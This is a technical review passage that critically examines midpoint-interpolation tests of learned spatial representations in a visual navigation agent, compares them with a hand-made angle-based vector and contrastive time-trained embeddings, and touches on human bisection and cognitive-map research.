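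All of Nascivera and colleagues' test flights began with at least 20% overlap between the view and the goal image. Without overlap, an agent in a new building can work out the goal's relative pose only from what it saw earlier. *Supervising Recurrent Vision Transformers from Bottlenecked Context* (2026) trains a recurrent memory to do this. The network receives a query image and predicts the pictured scene's pose relative to the robot's current pose. Because the pose is measured from the robot, the correct answer changes at every step even though the scene doesn't move.

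## Interpolating between learned places and directions

Decoding scores and distance correlations both use vectors that the network computed from real views. Muryy and colleagues also averaged the fused vectors of two contexts, producing a vector that did not come from any view, and checked whether their decoder placed it halfway between the two camera locations. They then ran a similar test on camera orientation.

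### Why they chose bisection

A floor plan with coordinates gives the point halfway between two known spots even if nobody has been there, whereas a table that lists one good action for each context has no entry for that point. Muryy and colleagues therefore used interpolation to test whether the network contains information about places and directions it did not learn about during training. In an earlier version of the paper, they also gave a biological reason for the test, arguing that any movement that depends on location needs an input the brain can interpolate, and that some models of the cerebellum produce movements by interpolating between stored inputs.

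People have done similar tasks, which are easier to imitate with a network than other tests of map-like knowledge. In triangle completion, for example, a person walks two sides of a triangle and then must return directly to the start. In bisection, the person only has to find a midpoint.

*Distance Estimation in Virtual and Real Environments using Bisection* (Bodenheimer, Meng and colleagues, 2007) compared bisection in real places with bisection in a virtual-reality headset. Each participant looked at a target person 15 m or 30 m away while a second person walked along the line between them until the participant judged this person to be halfway. In the headset, both people were avatars, and the participant moved one of them with a joystick. Three groups of 16 people made 16 judgments each. The table shows the average errors as a percentage of the correct distance to the midpoint. A negative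 number means people set the midpoint too close to themselves.

| Condition | 15 m, lawn | 15 m, hallway | 30 m, lawn | 30 m, hallway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real world | 1.0% | 0.8% | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| Real world, goggles that narrow the view | 2.1% | 2.5% | 1.4% | −3.7% |
| Virtual-reality headset | 2.6% | 5.3% | −10.4% | −11.9% |

The real-world results agree with older ones that Bodenheimer and colleagues cite. In 1955, Purdy and Gibson found an average error of about 3% for outdoor distances up to 270 m. Researchers still use the method. In *Distance Estimation in Virtual Reality*, 28 students used a mouse to move a virtual disk along the floor until it seemed halfway between them and a farther disk.

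In the headset, people placed the midpoint too far away at 15 m and too close at 30 m. Bodenheimer and colleagues considered whether each judgment was drawn towards the average of the earlier ones, which would stretch short distances and shrink long ones. They rejected this explanation because the same task in the real world did not produce the pattern. That does not rule it out, because the pull should be stronger when people are less certain, and their judgments were more variable in the headset. A decoder's estimates may be biased in the same way, since it can also reduce its errors by moving uncertain answers towards the average.

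People can bisect a distance accurately even if they misjudge its length. Someone who perceives every distance as 20% shorter than it is will still put the marker at the midpoint, because the error affects the half and the whole equally. Only a nonlinear distortion would shift the marker. If perceived distance grew with the 0.9 power of true distance, for example, the marker would be about 7% too close. *From pictures to reality* describes accurate bisection over large distances in open fields, but it also reports that people seem to underestimate how far away a target is in a different task.

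In the human task, people judge the midpoint themselves, but the agent is never asked for a midpoint or rewarded in training for finding one. The researchers average the vectors and the decoder produces the answer, so a correct answer may be due to the decoder.

### The procedure

The location test has four steps:

1. Take the fused vectors f₁ and f₂ for two contexts from the last scene-specific layer, along with the true camera locations y₁ and y₂.
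2. Average the vectors, number by number, to get (f₁ + f₂)/2.
3. Run the position decoder D, trained beforehand on single vectors, on this average.
4. Compare the decoded location with the true midpoint, (y₁ + y₂)/2.

The error is the distance between the two:

$$e = \left\lVert D\!\left(\frac{f_1 + f_2}{2}\right) - \frac{y_1 + y_2}{2} \right\rVert$$

To show many pairs in one plot, Muryy and colleagues used normalised coordinates, which put the two camera locations of every pair on the same two points and the correct answer halfway between them. They also plotted the error separately against the distance between the two locations, as a fraction of the largest such distance in the room.

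They tested all possible pairs of contexts. In the bathroom this gave 16,110 predicted midpoints, the same number as in their distance analysis. If these pairs again come from nine test locations, 14,400 of them join two different locations. Those 14,400 cover only 36 pairs of locations, each repeated in 400 combinations of orientation and goal, so the test includes far fewer distinct spatial problems than midpoints.

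Some of the midpoints are also points where the agent stood in training. These standing points form a grid, so the midpoint of two of them is itself a standing point whenever they are an even number of steps apart in both directions. If the bathroom's 45 locations formed a 9 by 5 grid, this would be true of 244 of the 990 pairs, or about a quarter. The agent could have seen the room from these midpoints many times during training, so only the remaining midpoints test places where it had never stood.

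### Results for location

For Zhu and colleagues' agent, the midpoint error did not rise steadily with the separation between the two locations. The plot's error axis runs from 0 to 0.4, presumably as a fraction of the largest separation in the room. If so, and if the largest separation were 4 m, an error of 0.1 would be 0.4 m, slightly less than one of the agent's steps. Muryy and colleagues give no average error in the text. They repeated the test in the bedroom, kitchen and living room, but discuss only the bathroom.

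In the published paper, Muryy and colleagues write that the vectors can be used for simple spatial tasks such as interpolating between two learned locations. But in the earlier version they called the results "relatively erratic", and Glennerster, one of the paper's authors, summed them up on a slide with "Could do better". These judgments are compatible, because the decoder can place midpoints better than chance and still scatter them widely. How much the result reveals about the agent depends on what else could have produced it.

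### What a correct midpoint proves

Suppose the decoder has the linear form D(f) = Wf + b, which is strictly called affine because of the added constant b. Then

$$D\!\left(\frac{f_1+f_2}{2}\right) = \frac{Wf_1 + b + Wf_2 + b}{2} = \frac{D(f_1)+D(f_2)}{2}.$$

Decoding the average of the two vectors gives the same location as decoding each one separately and averaging the results. If the decoder is accurate at both endpoints, it must also be accurate at the midpoint, so the test adds nothing to ordinary decoding.

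Decoding a midpoint is slightly easier than ordinary decoding because the errors at the two endpoints can partly cancel. If the true x coordinates are 1 m and 3 m and the decoder gives 1.2 m and 2.6 m, the endpoint errors are 0.2 m and 0.4 m, but the decoded midpoint of 1.9 m is off by only 0.1 m. When the two errors are independent and equally large on average, the typical midpoint error is about 30% smaller than the typical endpoint error.

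Vectors can also pass this test without any metric organisation, as in the earlier corridor example. The vectors for the two ends were (1, 30) and (5, 20), and the decoder read only the first number. Their average is (3, 25), which decodes to 3 m, the exact midpoint. But the vector the network produces at 3 m is (3, 40), which is 15 away from the average, while each end's vector is only 5.4 away from it.

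The published paper describes the decoders of Muryy and colleagues as flexible nonlinear functions, so the equation above need not hold for them. The earlier version described two or three fully connected "linear layers" and mentioned no nonlinear steps. Without nonlinear steps between them, the layers would combine into a single affine function, and the result of the midpoint test would follow entirely from the endpoint errors. The published description is more specific and probably correct.

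For a nonlinear decoder, the midpoint error has two parts. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the decoder's errors at the two endpoints. Then

$$D\!\left(\frac{f_1+f_2}{2}\right) - \frac{y_1+y_2}{2} = \frac{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}{2} + \left[D\!\left(\frac{f_1+f_2}{2}\right) - \frac{D(f_1)+D(f_2)}{2}\right].$$

The term in square brackets measures how far the decoder departs from affine behaviour between the two vectors. It is the only error that interpolation adds, and calculating it doesn't require the true locations. Muryy and colleagues report only the total error, so a large error could come from inaccurate endpoints, a strongly nonlinear decoder, or both.

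This bracketed term may help explain why the error does not rise steadily as the locations get farther apart. If the decoder is smooth, the term grows roughly with the square of the distance between the two vectors. That distance depends far more on whether the goals and orientations match than on how far apart the locations are. The term could therefore be larger for two contexts from neighbouring spots with different goals than for two from opposite ends of the room with the same goal.

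A small departure does not necessarily show that the agent's vectors are well organised. Dropout and a low learning rate can both affect how smooth a decoder becomes, so two decoders that are equally accurate on real vectors could decode the same averaged vector differently, even though the agent's network is the same.

### Averages that no view produces

In 80% of the bathroom pairs, the two contexts have different goals. The fused vectors mostly form a separate group for each goal, so the average of two vectors with different goals usually lies between groups. No view from the midpoint would produce this average, because the agent always receives a single goal image. The decoder has no training examples between the groups, so its output there depends on how it happens to generalize.

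If the decoder still finds the right midpoint, the simplest explanation is that it is close to affine over the whole region and that the differences between goals cancel out. Location would then affect the vectors in a similar way for different goals, which a researcher could test more directly by training a decoder on four goals and testing it on the fifth. If the decoder misses the midpoint, that would only mean it does not work between the groups, and the vectors for each goal could still have a perfectly regular spatial order.

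*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) studied how a language model answers questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving the model's activations in a straight line from one answer towards another made the probability jump between non-adjacent days. Near the middle of the path, unrelated words sometimes had a higher probability than any day. When the path instead followed a curve fitted to the model's real activations, the probability moved through the days in order.

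*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes interpolating to the midpoint between model activations that reflected normal distributions with different means. To move the mean from 300 to 500, the experimenters added half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700. The model's predictions reached a mean of 500 but were spread much more widely than the intended distribution. A decoder that estimated only the mean would not have detected this error.

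These experiments changed a model's later predictions, whereas Muryy and colleagues only decoded the averages. The experiments show why the decoded location is not enough, and why researchers should also compare the average with the vector the network produces at the midpoint. They don't establish that the navigation agent's vectors lie on a curve.

### Always guessing the centre

A decoder may also score well because midpoints tend to be near the middle of the room. Consider a one-dimensional room of length 1, with two endpoints a distance d apart. Their midpoint can lie anywhere from d/2 to 1 − d/2. If all positions in that range are equally likely, a decoder that always answers 1/2 makes an error between 0 and (1 − d)/2, with an average of

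$$\bar{e}_{\text{centre}}(d) = \frac{1-d}{4}.$$

| Separation of the endpoints (d) | Average error of always guessing the centre |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.25 | 0.188 |
| 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0 |

This decoder does not use the vectors, but its error falls steadily as the endpoints move apart. At the largest separation its error is zero, because the midpoint between the two ends of the room is the centre.

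The pattern is similar in two-dimensional rooms. In a square room, guessing the centre gives an average error of about 0.27 of the diagonal when the two locations are the same, and no error when they are in opposite corners. An error of 0.1 would therefore be good evidence of spatial information for two neighbouring locations, but weak evidence or none for locations near opposite walls.

The problem remains in normalised coordinates. For each pair whose midpoint lies to one side of the room's centre, there is usually another whose midpoint is equally far on the other side. A decoder that always guesses the centre could therefore also produce a cloud of predictions centred on the true midpoint.

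The position decoder of Muryy and colleagues surely does better than a constant guess, since their t-SNE plot shows some spatial order, but its estimates might still be biased towards the centre. Training to minimise squared error encourages this bias, because the best estimate under uncertainty is then the average of the possible locations. Suppose a decoder moves every estimate 30% of the way to the centre and is otherwise perfect. In the one-dimensional room, its average midpoint error would be 0.3 × (1 − d)/4, which falls from 0.075 when the separation d is 0 to zero when d is 1.

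The observed curve could combine this falling error with a rising error from the decoder's nonlinearity and a roughly constant error from noise at the endpoints. The total could then be flat or uneven. Muryy and colleagues contrast the observed curve with the steady rise in error for their hand-made relative visual direction vectors, which they expected of a geometric representation. Attraction to the centre could explain part of the difference, but they do not plot the centre-guess error. Plotting it would require only the camera locations they already had.

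### Averaging directions

The direction test uses camera orientations instead of locations. Muryy and colleagues averaged the vectors from pairs of views whose orientations were 0, 90 or 180 degrees apart, and decoded an angle from each average. The two views in a pair could come from different locations. The errors had no systematic bias, but their standard deviations were 34.4 degrees for views with the same orientation, 30.5 degrees for views 90 degrees apart and 26.9 degrees for opposite views.

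The spread was therefore largest where there was nothing to interpolate, and it mainly reflects how well the decoder recovers an orientation. Since the agent had only four orientations, an answer within 45 degrees of the truth would still identify the right one. If the errors were normally distributed, about 81% of the pairs would fall within that range, compared with 25% by chance. That is lower than we might expect from the t-SNE plot, where the orientations separate clearly, and suggests that some of the error comes from the decoder.

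Only interpolating between views 90 degrees apart tests a direction new to the agent, such as 45 degrees, because the midpoint of two opposite views is one of the four orientations it had already used.

The jump from 360 degrees back to 0 makes squared error awkward for angles, and it also distorts averages. The direction halfway between 0 and 270 degrees is 315, but the average of the two numbers is 135, the opposite direction. An affine decoder that recovers every orientation perfectly would therefore be wrong by 180 degrees when interpolating between these two.

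Decoding the cosine and sine instead of the angle solves this case. For 0 and 270 degrees, the average cosine is 0.5 and the average sine is −0.5, which give the correct direction, 315 degrees. But for 0 and 180 degrees, both averages are zero, so the result has no direction. Opposite directions have two midpoints, here 90 and 270 degrees, and neither is more correct, so this is not a defect of the method.

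Muryy and colleagues do not explain how they scored such pairs, but they probably left them out or adjusted their angles first. With equal numbers of views in each orientation, a quarter of the pairs that are 90 degrees apart combine views at 0 and 270 degrees. If all of these had errors of 180 degrees, the standard deviation of the errors would be at least 78 degrees. The reported value is 30.5 degrees, and the plotted errors lie between −100 and 100 degrees.

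The way the spread changes also suggests that the decoder predicted the angle as an ordinary number. If it had predicted cosines and sines, opposite views should have the largest spread, because their cosines and sines nearly cancel when averaged and small errors then determine the resulting angle. In the reported results, opposite views have the smallest spread.

A decoder that predicts an ordinary number can again reduce its error by predicting the middle value, which is 135 degrees for the labels 0, 90, 180 and 270. The next table gives the root-mean-square error of always answering 135, leaving out the pair 0 and 270. The last column comes from a simple model in which the decoder moves every answer 24% of the way towards 135 and adds random errors with a standard deviation of 24.7 degrees.

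| Angle between the views | Correct answers | Always answering 135° | Reported spread | Simple model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 100.6° | 34.4° | 34.5° |
| 90° | 45°, 135°, 225° | 73.5° | 30.5° | 30.4° |
| 180° | 90°, 180° | 45.0° | 26.9° | 27.0° |

The model closely matches the reported values, but it has two adjustable numbers for three results, so other explanations remain possible. It does show that the spread can fall at larger angles even if the vectors don't support interpolation better there. The decoder's advantage over the constant answer shrinks from 66% for matching views to 40% for opposite views.

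A pull towards 135 degrees would also be compatible with the lack of systematic bias. In the model, the decoder's estimates are on average about 32 degrees too high for views at 0 degrees and about 32 degrees too low for views at 270 degrees, and these errors cancel when averaged over all orientations. The penalty on large weights in the angle decoder could contribute to such a pull, because small weights limit how far the estimates can move from a constant. Plotting the errors separately for each orientation would show whether the pull occurred.

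### A stronger version of the test

A more informative test would keep the goal and camera orientation fixed. Both vectors would then come from the same group, where distances between vectors partly follow distances in the room. The test would also use only pairs of positions whose midpoint is a standing point, so that the network can process a real view from there. The hypothetical 9 by 5 grid has 244 such pairs, which would give 4,880 tests across the 20 combinations of goal and orientation.

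The researcher would then leave each midpoint out of the decoder's training, with all 20 of its contexts. Otherwise, the decoder might recognise something close to a vector it had already learned. Three comparisons would help to interpret the error on the averaged vector:

| Comparison | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Always guess the centre of the room | Whether the vectors contribute anything at this separation |
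| Decode both endpoints and average the locations | Whether averaging the vectors gives a different answer from averaging the decoded locations |
| Decode the real vector from the midpoint | How much of the error remains without interpolation |

The most direct measurement would not use a decoder. If f_m is the real vector at the midpoint, a researcher can calculate

$$q = \frac{\left\lVert \frac{f_1+f_2}{2} - f_m \right\rVert}{\lVert f_1 - f_2 \rVert}.$$

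A value of 0 means the average and the real midpoint vector are identical. At 0.5, the average is as far from the real midpoint vector as it is from each endpoint. In the corridor example, q is about 1.4 for the two ends, even though the decoded midpoint is exactly right. Another useful check would be how often the midpoint's vector is the closest real vector to the average, excluding the two endpoints.

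Even a well-trained agent should not score 0 on every pair at this layer. Suppose the camera faces the same way as the goal image, and the two locations are four steps short of the goal and two steps beyond it, so the midpoint is one step short. Ignoring the discount, the correct values are 9.96 and 9.98 at the endpoints and 9.99 at the midpoint. The critic's output is an affine function of the last layer, so it assigns the average of the endpoint vectors a value of 9.97. If the critic is accurate, the real midpoint vector must therefore differ from that average, though the difference may be small and confined to directions in activation space that do not affect the decoded location.

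For directions, the researcher could render views at 45 degrees, which the simulator's 3D engine should allow even though the agent never turns to that angle. The frozen network would turn each view into a real vector to compare with the average of its two neighbours. The researcher would ideally compare views from the same location and score the answers by the shortest way around the circle. Opposite views have two midpoints, so they would need a separate score that accepts either one, which would reduce the spread of random answers from 104 degrees to 52.

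## Representations in which midpoints fall in the right place

Averaging two fused vectors from Zhu and colleagues' agent gives midpoints that scatter widely around the correct place. Other representations without coordinates do better. Muryy and colleagues built one by hand to compare with the agent. Eysenbach, Myers and colleagues (2024), in *Inference via Interpolation*, trained vectors on the order in which states occur. They proved that, under two assumptions, the average of two such vectors represents a state on the way between the two states they represent.

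### A vector made of angles

The hand-made vector, called the relative visual direction (RVD) representation, lists the angles between pairs of visible points. The scene is a flat plane with N points on it and a camera at C. For every ordered pair of points, the vector contains the angle between them as measured clockwise at the camera:

$$\varepsilon = \{\alpha_{ij} = \angle P_i C P_j : i \neq j\}$$

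This makes N² − N numbers, or 9,900 for 100 points. Many are redundant, because the angle from point j to point i is 360 degrees minus the angle from i to j, and the directions of 99 points relative to the remaining one determine the whole list. Turning the camera shifts every point's direction equally, so the angles don't change.

Muryy and colleagues chose angles because human vision is much more sensitive to the separation between two points than to the absolute direction of either.

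Some angles change much faster than others as the camera moves, an effect called parallax. Suppose a lamp stands 2 m in front of the camera, with two mountain peaks 10 km behind the lamp. If the camera moves 1 m sideways, the direction of the lamp changes by 27 degrees and the direction of each peak by less than 0.006 degrees. The angle between the lamp and either peak therefore changes far more than the angle between the two peaks.

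To measure parallax, Muryy and colleagues place several sub-cameras a short distance from C and calculate the average relative change in each angle. With K sub-cameras, and with β for the angle between points i and j as sub-camera k measures it, the parallax of the pair is

$$\psi_{ij} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(1 - \frac{\beta_{ij}^{(k)}}{\alpha_{ij}}\right).$$

A mask then keeps only the 30% of angles with the smallest parallax. The printed formula averages signed changes, which would partly cancel for sub-cameras on opposite sides of C. But the angles are ranked by magnitude, so the calculation probably used absolute values.

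Because the formula divides by the angle, the mask is more likely to keep the larger angle of each matching pair. For example, a change of 1 degree is 10% of a 10-degree angle but only 0.3% of the matching 350-degree angle. The mask therefore does not simply select the most distant pairs of points.

### Why distant points make averaging work

Averaging gives the right midpoint if every angle changes in proportion to the camera's movement. This is nearly true for distant points but not for nearby ones. Suppose the camera starts directly in front of the lamp and moves 4 m sideways. The angle between the lamp and a peak behind it grows from 0 to 63.4 degrees. The average is 31.7 degrees, which the camera would measure after 1.24 m, short of the true midpoint at 2 m. If a tree 50 m away replaces the lamp, the angle grows from 0 to 4.57 degrees, and the camera would measure the average after 1.997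 m.

Over a region where all the angles behave like the tree's, the vector is nearly an affine function of the camera's location y:

$$\varepsilon(y) \approx \varepsilon(y_0) + J(y - y_0)$$

Here J is a matrix that contains each angle's rate of change. The average of two vectors is then very nearly the vector at the midpoint. The distance between two vectors is

$$\lVert \varepsilon(y_1) - \varepsilon(y_2) \rVert \approx \sqrt{(y_1 - y_2)^\top J^\top J\,(y_1 - y_2)}.$$

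If the points surround the camera fairly evenly, a step in any direction changes the vector by about the same amount, and distances between vectors are proportional to distances in the scene. If all the points are to the north, at different distances, a step east or west usually changes the vector more than a step north. The midpoints are still right, but the distances match less well. Correct midpoints are therefore a weaker requirement than metric organisation.

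Relying on distant points is a disadvantage when the measurements contain errors. An error of 0.1 degrees in direction corresponds to a sideways shift of less than 4 mm for the lamp, 9 cm for the tree and 17 m for a peak. Muryy and colleagues describe no measurement noise in their simulation, and its absence would favour distant points.

### Distances and midpoints

In the distance test, Muryy and colleagues placed 2,500 cameras on a 50 by 50 grid in the middle fifth of a scene with 100 random points. They chose the mask at the central camera and applied it to all the others. They then measured each camera's distance from the central one, in the scene and in vector space, and the two distances had a correlation of 0.99. The result therefore does not cover pairs of cameras that are both far from the centre. A t-SNE plot of the vectors reproduced the regular grid.

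The midpoint test used 36 cameras on a 6 by 6 grid, which make 630 pairs. For each pair, they averaged the two masked vectors and searched a fine grid of locations for the camera whose vector came closest to the average:

$$C^\star = \arg\min_{C_k} \left\lVert \frac{\varepsilon_{C_i} + \varepsilon_{C_j}}{2} - \varepsilon_{C_k} \right\rVert$$

Most of the matches fell near the true midpoints. This is better evidence of regular organisation than the agent's test provides, because the method uses no trained decoder, which could have supplied the regularity itself. However, the method returns a location even if the average is far from every real vector, and the paper does not report how far the averages were from their matches. The search also requires the correct vector for every candidate location. The researchers could calculate these from the known positions of the points, but an agent would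 have to remember or predict them.

Midpoint error rises steadily with the separation of the two cameras because the angles follow a slight curve as the camera moves, and the error from averaging two points on a smooth curve grows roughly with the square of their separation. A vector containing only the camera's x and y coordinates would give perfect midpoints at every separation, so this rise is not a general sign of geometric knowledge.

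Using the 30% of angles with the largest parallax made the midpoints less accurate and broke down the regular arrangement of the vectors. A few nearby points probably caused most of these effects. Their angles change by tens of degrees, so they dominate the distance between vectors, and the change is strongly nonlinear. Two points can also swap order as the camera passes them, which makes the clockwise angle between them jump between almost 0 and almost 360 degrees.

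Using all 9,900 angles was also worse than using the selected 30%, even though the full list includes those angles. A trained decoder could learn to ignore the unhelpful angles, so it would decode location at least as well from the full list. But nearest match gives every angle equal weight, so the extra angles obscure the useful ones.

For camera orientation, Muryy and colleagues averaged positions in the list of angles instead of averaging vectors. They ordered the list by the direction of the first point in each pair. For each of two camera directions, they took the points visible in a 90-degree field of view and averaged the list positions of the angles between those points. The mean of the two averages gave the halfway direction. The errors were much smaller than the agent's, but the directions were already built into the order of the list.

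### What the hand-made vector receives in advance

| | RVD vector | Agent's fused vector |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Exact angles between 100 identified points | Camera frames and a goal image |
| Field of view | All directions, with nothing hidden | One direction, with walls and furniture in the way |
| Effect of changing camera orientation or goal | None | Large |
| Pairs behind the overall correlation | Each camera with the central camera | All pairs of test contexts |
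| Method of finding midpoints | Nearest match | Trained decoder |

The simulation identifies every point, so each place in the list always refers to the same pair. A network that receives pictures has to find the points and match them between views, which is a large part of the problem. In a real room, furniture would also hide some points, so some entries in the list would be empty.

Muryy and colleagues warn that comparing the size of the two models' errors is unfair because their inputs differ. The correlations also need to be compared carefully. Goal and orientation don't affect the RVD vector, so its correlation of 0.99 is most comparable to the agent's 0.67 for contexts that share both, rather than the 0.09 for all contexts. The remaining gap could still come from the easier input or from the choice of camera pairs.

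The vector also contains less information about scene layout than its regular arrangement suggests. A single list of angles gives the direction of each point but not its distance, so a camera at the corresponding spot in a room twice as large would measure exactly the same angles. Muryy and colleagues write that the representation contains everything needed to reconstruct the scene in three dimensions, but this can only be true of vectors from several locations taken together, or of a vector together with its parallax.

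### Images or maps

Glennerster, who helped design the RVD vector, has since argued more broadly that brains navigate without a map in fixed coordinates. *Understanding 3D vision as a policy network* (Glennerster, 2023) compares spatial behaviour to a long list of reflexes, each linking a sensory state and a goal to an action. A person looking at five objects can make 20 different eye movements from one to another, and an RVD vector for five points has 20 entries, so the vector can be read as a list of eye movements.

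*Navigating image space* (Glennerster, 2025) describes how such angles could specify a location in stages, like a postal address. In a scene with mountains, a forest and a picnic table, the angles between the mountains are almost constant over a huge area, so they identify only the region. Adding the trees narrows the location, and adding the table narrows it further. The angles of nearby points change quickly from one place to the next, which makes these points useful for specifying a location but also makes them spoil averaging.

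Part of the evidence against people relying on a map is weak, because it comes from a mistake that someone with a map could also make. At Reading station, Glennerster used to leave one of two symmetrical lifts and take the wrong direction about half the time, because the views from the two exits are almost identical but face opposite ways. The argument is that a person relying on a map would do equally well whether or not the views looked alike. But even someone with a perfect map has to work out where they are on it and which way they are facing, and two identical views can mislead them about both. Map-building robots can make the same mistake when they recognise places by appearance.

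Differences in performance between tasks are harder to explain with a single map. In *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments*, Muryy and Glennerster (2021) had people learn virtual mazes that could not exist physically. According to Glennerster's summary of the results, people could plan a successful route to a target while pointing towards it with errors of up to 180 degrees. Muryy and Glennerster explain this with a labelled graph, which records the routes between places and may also include each route's length and the angles at junctions. The lengths and angles do not have to be consistent with one another, so people can use the graph to choose a successful route and still point in the wrong direction.

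Defenders of maps can reply that a badly distorted map is still a map. *Metric information in cognitive maps* (Baumann and Mallot, 2023) reanalysed an experiment in which Warren and colleagues put two invisible "wormholes" into a virtual hedge maze. Walking into one moved people to another part of the maze and rotated them by 90 degrees, but only one of 50 participants reported anything odd. When the walls disappeared and people had to walk straight to a remembered object, they set off in directions biased towards the wormholes. Warren and colleagues concluded that people had learned a labelled graph.

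Baumann and Mallot built such a graph and searched for flat coordinates that fitted its lengths and angles as closely as possible. The resulting map misrepresented the maze but was internally consistent, and it predicted people's directions as well as the graph did. *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments* (McAvan and McNamara, 2026) describes experiments with similar results, in which people explored curved virtual spaces and then pointed to objects as if the spaces had been flat.

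This reply works for the wormhole directions. It less easily explains why people choose good routes but point the wrong way in the same maze, because one distorted map would have to account for both. The graph explanation, by contrast, is hard to refute. Muryy and Glennerster acknowledge that a graph with sufficiently accurate labels would let a person point as accurately as a map would. Glennerster also concedes that the two hypotheses often predict very similar behaviour.

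The midpoint test also cannot show whether a representation contains coordinates, because a list of coordinates passes it and so does the RVD vector, which contains none. Glennerster overstates the opposite case by describing the representation in Zhu and colleagues' agent as containing very little information about the agent's location. A low distance correlation does not rule out accurate decoding of location.

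### Vectors trained on time

The RVD vector gives good midpoints because its designers chose which angles to keep. Eysenbach and colleagues obtained a similar property through contrastive learning, which trains a network to distinguish related pairs of inputs from unrelated ones. They made related pairs from a state in a recorded journey and a later state in the same journey, and unrelated pairs by combining states at random.

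The network turns each state x into a vector ψ(x) of k numbers. A learned matrix A converts this vector into a prediction of the vectors that will follow. Training makes the distance between Aψ(x) and ψ(x⁺) small if x⁺ came later in the same journey, and large if the two states are unrelated. The matrix is there because journeys are not always reversible. Climbing a mountain, for example, takes longer than sledging down it. A further term keeps the average squared length of the vectors below ck, where c is a constant. The training involves no reward and no goal image.

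The theorem rests on two assumptions. The first is that, over all states in the data, the vectors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with the same variance in every direction:

$$\psi \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\, cI)$$

The other is that distances between vectors exactly reflect how much more likely one state is to follow another than to turn up by chance:

$$e^{-\frac{1}{2}\lVert A\psi(x_0) - \psi(x)\rVert^2} = \frac{p(x \text{ occurs later} \mid x_0)}{C\,p(x)},$$

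where C is the same for all pairs.

Eysenbach and colleagues give reasons for both assumptions. Contrastive training spreads the vectors out, and a normal distribution is the most spread out, as measured by entropy, for a given average squared length. The equation for distances holds if training reaches its optimum. They leave open how errors in the assumptions would affect the result.

In a maze, both assumptions can only be approximately true. A location has two coordinates, so a smooth network maps all the locations onto a surface, which cannot fill a space of many dimensions the way a normal distribution does. Also, if A is the identity matrix, the left side of the equation above equals 1 whenever x and x₀ are the same state. Every place would then need the same probability of a return visit, relative to how often it occurs in the data, but an agent that wanders at random generally lingers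 more in a dead end than at an open junction.

### When the waypoint is the plain average

Let ψ₀ and ψ₊ be the vectors of a starting state and a later state. The theorem says that the vector of a waypoint between them follows a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ:

$$\mu = \Sigma\,(A\psi_0 + A^\top\psi_+), \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{c}{c+1}A^\top A + \frac{c+1}{c}I$$

The proof combines two requirements. The waypoint has to be a likely successor of the start, and the end has to be a likely successor of the waypoint. In the simplest case, A is the identity matrix and c is very large. The logarithm of the waypoint's probability is then, apart from a constant,

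$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \psi_w - \psi_0 \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \psi_+ - \psi_w \rVert^2.$$

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to ψ_w is zero:

$$(\psi_0 - \psi_w) + (\psi_+ - \psi_w) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \psi_w = \frac{\psi_0 + \psi_+}{2}$$

The best estimate of the waypoint is therefore the plain average of the two vectors, the same operation that Muryy and colleagues applied to the agent. For several waypoints, the same case gives evenly spaced points on the straight line between the vectors, so four waypoints would be 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way along.

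The average stops being correct if training limits the length of the vectors too strongly. With A still equal to the identity matrix, the mean is

$$\mu = \frac{2c(c+1)}{c^2 + (c+1)^2} \cdot \frac{\psi_0 + \psi_+}{2}.$$

The first factor is over 0.999 when c is 100, 0.8 when c is 1, and 0.02 when c is 0.01. In the last case, the predicted waypoint is close to the origin whatever the start and end are. If A is a rotation and c is large, the waypoint is the average of a forward prediction from the start and a backward prediction from the end.

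The theorem describes the average of many possible waypoints. Eysenbach and colleagues define a waypoint by two random waiting times with the same distribution, one from the start to the waypoint and one from the waypoint to the end. For a journey with a given number of steps, the waypoint is equally likely to fall anywhere along the way, so it is halfway only on average.

### Using the averages to cross a maze

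Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-dimensional maze, using journeys that other researchers had recorded. The observations were numbers describing the agent's state, not camera images. A simple controller that heads for a target could reach nearby goals but mostly failed at distant ones. The team then inferred a series of waypoints from the vectors of the start and the goal, and had the controller head for each in turn. The success rate on the most difficult goals rose from 18% to 84%.

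Eysenbach and colleagues also tried interpolating between the principal components of the two states, which are linear combinations of the original numbers. This did not improve the controller, so a nonlinear encoder was necessary. Nor did averaging the vectors from VIP, a method that learns vectors reflecting how far apart states are in time. In another test, the contrastive vectors predicted intermediate states of a robot hand opening a door more accurately than either alternative. The researchers suggest that VIP's vectors probably contain similar information but not in a form that makes interpolation work.

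Vectors can represent travel time perfectly even when the average of two of them doesn't identify the position halfway between. Suppose a corridor has 11 positions, numbered 0 to 10, and the vector for position n has ten entries, of which the first n are 1 and the rest are 0. The vector for position 3 is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The squared distance between any two vectors equals the number of steps between their positions, so these vectors represent travel time perfectly. The average of the vectors for the two ends has 0.5 in every entry. Its squared distance from each of the 11 vectors is 10 × 0.25, or 2.5, so position 5 is no closer a match than any other position.

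A linear decoder that adds up the entries would still give the right answer, 5, so whether these vectors pass the midpoint test depends on how the researcher decodes the average. VIP's vectors may not have this form, but the example shows that distances in the right order do not guarantee usable averages.

### Halfway in travel

A contrastive midpoint is halfway along the path an agent would travel, which can be far from the midpoint of a straight line. Suppose an agent stands 1 m south of a long wall, its goal is directly opposite, 1 m north of the wall, and the only door is 10 m to the east. The straight-line midpoint is inside the wall. The shortest path is 20.1 m long, and its midpoint is the doorway, 10 m from the straight-line midpoint. A controller needs to head for the doorway, but the test used by Muryy and colleagues would count that midpoint as a 10 m error.

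The vectors also depend on the recorded journeys. If the agent usually took a detour, the vectors would reflect the detour's travel time, even if a shorter route existed.

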